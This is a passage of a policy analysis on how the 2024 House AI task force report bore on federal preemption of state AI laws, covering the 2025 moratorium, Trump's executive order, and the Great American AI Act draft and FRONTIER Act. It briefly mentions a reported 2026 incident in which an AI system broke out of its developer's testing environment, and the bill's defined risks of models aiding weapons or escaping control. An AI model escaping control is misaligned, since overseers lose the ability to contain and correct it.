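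These totals depend heavily on definitions. MultiState's total includes bills on driverless cars, study committees and funding for AI courses. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) sorts 1,033 bills tracked by the National Conference of State Legislatures and classifies 10.5 per cent, or about 108, as covering private-sector use. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, attributes a count of 589 private-sector bills to the same conference. The larger figure probably includes bills on health, housing and other subjects that also bind companies.

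The most direct challenge to the claim that state AI laws form a patchwork came from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that accepts the case for a well-drafted federal standard. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33 (12 per cent) contained rules specific to developers or deployers. Those 33 laws came from twelve states. Hayden was responding to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who had spoken of 1,200 bills and fifty states going in fifty directions.

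Supporters of preemption tend to cite the number of proposed bills, and their counts are accurate. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted 726 pending bills in March 2026. They include a New Jersey bill that would make companies run safety tests and report the results to the state, and a Hawaii bill that would require testing before a product reaches the market. These duties would be substantial if the bills passed, but MultiState notes that fewer than 15 per cent of state bills on any subject become law.

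Hayden's percentage is a poor measure of the burden on a company, which depends on how many state laws apply to it and whether they differ. Twelve states can mean twelve sets of rules, which worries Engine, the startup lobby that published *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). In Maine, a firm that sells a companion chatbot must tell users that they are not talking to a person if they might reasonably think otherwise. In New York, it needs a protocol for users who talk of harming themselves. California requires both, as well as a reminder every three hours for minors to take a break. A firm can obey all three states' rules by building for California, so they are not "contradictory", the word Thierer used for state rules. But the firm still has to read them all, which is harder for a company of five people than for Google.

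Thierer also predicted that 2025 would bring the "mother of all regulatory patchworks" as other states copied Colorado. The number of state AI bills nearly doubled, but none of the Colorado-style discrimination bills became law, and Virginia's governor vetoed the one that came closest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that legislators had turned from broad frameworks to narrower rules on disclosure.

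States kept legislating in 2026. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counted more than 1,500 bills by June, and since 1 October Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved. The two sides disagree about what compliance costs a company, which none of these counts measures. A study like the one the task force recommended would have been a reasonable way to start measuring it.

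## Whether the report shaped the preemption fights from 2025 on

The report had little influence on the fights over state AI law from 2025 on. In May 2025, five months after the task force published it, the House took up a broad ban on state AI rules without having commissioned the study of existing law that the task force had recommended. The report had more effect on a package of less disputed proposals that Obernolte and Lieu introduced together in 2026.

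### The moratorium and what came after it

On 3 April 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute asked the House Energy and Commerce Committee to override state AI laws that burden interstate commerce (Thierer 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). He doubted that Congress could agree on what to override, so he proposed a learning-period moratorium on certain new federal and state AI rules.

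The committee put a moratorium into that year's budget bill. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and a late compromise to shorten it to five years failed. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

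Republican leaders tried again in November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was looking for support to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and called for "one Federal Standard". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill". Congress passed the defence bill in December without it.

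Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a unit to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. He also threatened states with laws on that list with the loss of some broadband funding. A president cannot override state law by executive order alone, so the White House still needed legislation. In March 2026 it published a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", as ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes.

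### What the moratorium owed to the report

Congress considered a learning period soon after the task force discussed the idea, but the timing is weak evidence that the report influenced Congress. R Street had proposed learning periods in May 2024, seven months before the report came out, and Thierer had testified before the task force, so the members are more likely to have taken the idea from him than he is to have taken it from them. Neither section 43201(c) nor the December order mentions the task force.

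Thierer cited the report in favour of a moratorium, but not for anything it says about state law. In April he quoted the members' hope that the country would remain "the world's undisputed leader" in responsible AI. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, from a House hearing the next month, cited the report to show that Congress could still make national policy while a moratorium held back the states. He left out the preemption chapter, which he had criticised sharply in 2024.

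He had good reason to leave it out, because the moratorium did much of what the members had warned about. They had noted that learning periods can go on indefinitely, and the House proposed ten years at the outset. Unlike the internet tax ban of 1998, the House's moratorium didn't set up a commission to study the subject while it was in force. It went further than Thierer's proposal by covering laws already in force, but less far by leaving federal agencies free to regulate.

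The members had also said that the definitions in a preemption statute must suit its purpose. The broad term "automated decision systems" covers a lot of ordinary scoring software. Until 2035, Colorado could not have required the retailer in the earlier example to assess its hiring tool.

The law professor Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that the section barred state rules entirely and put no federal oversight in their place. He is right about the oversight, but "entirely" slightly overstates the ban, because the section spared general laws that treat AI like any comparable system. Thierer relied on such laws when he told the House that a moratorium would not leave consumers unprotected.

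Opponents of preemption had more to quote from the report than Thierer did, but they seem to have made little use of it. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference told Quinlan that the November proposal had nothing to do with defence and reflected the industry's lobbying. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, came closer to the task force's reasoning in *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, where he rejected "blanket moratoriums" and said Congress should learn from the states. The task force had also argued for state experiments, as many people had before it.

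Congress does not appear to have commissioned the recommended study. The Commerce Department's list is a poor substitute because an official who has to find onerous laws has no reason to record what those laws achieve.

### How the members divided

Twenty-two of the task force's 24 members were still in the House when it voted on the budget bill on 22 May 2025. All eleven Republicans voted for it and all eleven Democrats voted against it. The bill was mainly about taxes and spending, so these votes are weak evidence of the members' views on AI compared with their statements and later work.

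By February 2025, Obernolte had said, in remarks that Thierer quoted, that AI was "very clearly an interstate commerce issue" and that fifty sets of state rules would be an enormous barrier to entry. Two months earlier, he had signed a report that took no position on preemption. He probably hadn't changed his mind, since Thierer said Obernolte had wanted some form of preemption all along.

Another Republican from the task force, Darrell Issa, chaired a September 2025 hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In testimony there, Thierer (2025) proposed that Congress take over regulation of frontier models and leave states to police harmful uses of AI through their general laws. Obernolte's draft bill the following June also separates development from use, whereas the task force had said only that preemption could be selective.

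The Center for AI Policy had asked for the bipartisan task force to continue. In December 2025, House Democrats instead set up their own commission. Its leaders included Lieu and Valerie Foushee, both from the task force. Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported that other Democrats from the task force would have "key roles".

Lieu and Obernolte could still work together when preemption was left out. On 27 April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than twenty bipartisan proposals. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) says the bill would implement key recommendations from the report. The bill covers voluntary standards, shared research resources, the government's own use of AI, worker training, and penalties for AI-enabled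 fraud. The announcement does not mention state laws. This is the best-documented case of the report's influence on legislation, and it concerns subjects the members had already agreed on.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Less than six weeks later, on 4 June 2026, Obernolte published a discussion draft of a very different bill, the Great American AI Act, with a different Democrat, Lori Trahan, who had not served on the task force. In an accompanying op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that policy for such a technology "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

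The draft offers the industry relief from some state laws and imposes federal duties in return. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would also have to hire an auditor, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to check whether the plan was good enough and whether the developer was following it. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

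For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws specifically about developing AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws would still apply. ArentFox Schiff points out that the main duties on developers would also expire after three years, so Congress would have to return to the subject. That fits the task force's incremental approach and partly addresses the warning about learning periods. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that the restriction on states would end, since Congress repeatedly renewed the internet tax ban.

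The sponsors claimed a connection with the task force. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who had served on the task force, said the draft "builds on the bipartisan House AI Task Force." The summary, however, mentions the task force only once, in a section on AI literacy. The rules for frontier developers more obviously draw on state law. IAPP's *A view from DC* found them remarkably similar to the frameworks in California, New York and Illinois, and traced the independent audits to Illinois. The draft would override the state laws it resembles. Congress would be learning from state experiments, as the task force had suggested it could, though these had not run for long.

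### The objections and the sponsors' replies

Safety groups liked the duties better than the preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that state legislators had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled, and that a federal ceiling would stop them from responding to new harms. His group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban.

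Trahan's office replied that rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers belong at the federal level, and that state attorneys general would help enforce them. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said states could still protect children. The sponsors stressed that they had released a draft to hear complaints before introducing a bill.

Some opponents thought the preemption would reach further than its sponsors said. This is hard to settle, as the hiring tool shows. A state rule that makes the retailer check its software for bias concerns use, while one that makes the vendor disclose its training data concerns development. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override a California law of the second kind. A rule that makes the vendor test for bias before selling the software could count as regulating either use or development, and a court would have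 to decide.

Lieu, Foushee and their fellow co-chair Josh Gottheimer rejected the draft on the day it came out. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) says it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu later objected that there were many issues the draft did not cover, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed it, had already conceded that it would not address everything and called it an encouraging first step. Lieu's complaint is in tension with his earlier support for legislating in small steps, but Democrats have less reason to accept a narrow bill if it also takes powers away from the states.

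The draft also had critics in industry and organised labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was wary of strict requirements on companies. The Center for Data Innovation, which had praised the 2024 report, was more welcoming. Speaking for the Center in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) called the draft one of the most serious federal attempts yet at a national framework, though she wanted changes to the details.

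### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. It drops the draft's sections on work, education and research and concentrates on the most powerful models. Peters said that advice from researchers and civil society had produced a better bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Houchin pointed to an incident that week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment.

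The duties increase with a developer's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets them out in three tiers:

- Every developer of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.
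- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

The largest change from the June draft would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The power would be exclusive, so a president could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

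The preemption is narrower than in June. States could not impose new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. They could still regulate companies that use AI and pass laws to protect minors. But the summary gives no end date, so the sponsors seem to have traded a broad temporary ban for a narrow permanent one.

| Subject | Task force report, 2024 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
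|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No position | Three-year bar on laws aimed at model development | Bar on state duties for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Main regulator | Existing agencies in each sector | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Safety checks | Voluntary standards and more research | Licensed auditors for large developers | Annual audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |
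| Power to stop a model | None | None | Emergency orders |
| Study of existing law | Federal and state law | Federal law only | None |

Both bills keep some of the task force's approach. They leave hiring tools and medical software to the authorities that already oversee them, and they add rules only for a problem that existing law handles badly. A model that can help make a weapon is a good candidate for a new law under the novelty test, though the task force's members had not recommended one.

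The bills' treatment of catastrophic risk is new. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered incidents include a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping its developer's control. Jason Green-Lowe had complained in 2024 that the task force's members neglected both dangers. His criticism may have contributed to the change, but the state laws and the incidents of 2026 are more likely causes.

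The bill has its own weak points. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a great deal of danger. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law might not cover those models at all.

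LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors. Only two of them, Obernolte and Franklin, served on the task force, and both are Republicans. Obernolte had found Democratic partners on the question the report left open, but none of them had written the report with him.

### After the midterm elections

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and neither had acted on it by September. That month, McDaniel found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but did not expect a law to pass quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

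Democratic gains in the November midterms may change the terms of a deal. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In June, Lieu promised that the Democratic commission would produce a framework by the end of the year. As of early December, Congress had enacted neither a general preemption of state AI laws nor a federal law for frontier models. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it expires on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
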